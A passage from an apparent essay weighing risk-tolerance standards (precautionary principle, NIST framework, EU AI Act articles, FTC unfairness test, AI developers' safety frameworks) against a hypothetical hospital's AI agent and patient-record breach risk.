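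The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Under this version, the hospital can't refuse to limit access to records merely because the 6% is a guess. The strong version requires whoever wants to introduce a new system to prove that it is safe. If "safe" meant free of risk, the hospital could never do this, because no test can establish zero risk.

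Strong precaution would also leave the hospital with its present system, which has a 7% chance of a breach, higher than any version of the agent. Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because people who apply it consider the risks of acting and overlook the risks of not acting. He accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, where it can be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if that doesn't mean giving up too much. This narrower principle might apply to a developer whose model could help to start an epidemic, but hardly to a hospital that could cause a $20 million loss.

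### What current laws and frameworks require

Few current texts adopt one of these standards in pure form. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) comes close to the marginal rule. It warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort can waste scarce resources. It lets organisations decide how much risk to tolerate, but advises them to stop developing or using a system that poses an unacceptable risk, such as severe or catastrophic harm, until they can manage that risk. This adds a ceiling to the marginal rule, though the framework gives no number for it.

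The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its *Article 9* (European Commission) requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and control those they can't eliminate.

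Technical feasibility, taken literally, doesn't depend on price, so the hospital's supplier might have to isolate the computers. But the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate, and it requires an "appropriate balance" between measures. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the article as a form of reasonable practicability, under which providers can stop when further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. This reading is sensible, but the article doesn't use the words "grossly disproportionate". Teichmann also notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as lost privacy, and expects standards bodies and regulators to supply them.

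A feasible fix for a machine learning system may still be unaffordable because retraining is expensive, and it can also reduce accuracy. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, therefore expect developers to leave some known flaws in place and limit the damage instead. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows for this by requiring an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, with measures suited to the circumstances and the risks, including measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to fool a model.

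Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* delayed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency. The National Law Review reports that they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that only handles appointments and routine letters might not count as high-risk.

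The same regulation bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, the ban is set to take effect on 2 December 2026. The ban still allows some residual risk. If a system was not designed to make such images, its provider breaks the rule only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's introduction says safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards. One successful jailbreak would therefore not automatically put a provider in breach.

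The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" business practices, which by law are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 2015 case about data breaches at the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court described this test as a cost-benefit analysis that includes the probability and size of the harm and the cost of stronger security. The test is therefore close to the Hand formula, with the added condition that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury. Patients can't reasonably avoid a risk they don't know about, so a hospital that refused to limit its agent's access would have a weak defence. However, the Commission has limited power over non-profit organisations, so if the hospital were one, the Commission might have to act against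 the company that supplied the agent.

AI developers have written their own standards for much larger harms. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures are voluntary. These frameworks usually require stronger safeguards once a model's capabilities cross a set threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area.

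This resembles a ceiling, but the framework doesn't say what probability would be low enough. The standard also partly depends on what rivals do, since OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework doesn't settle the hospital's case, because a leak of every record it holds would do $20 million of harm, thousands of times less than the framework counts as severe.
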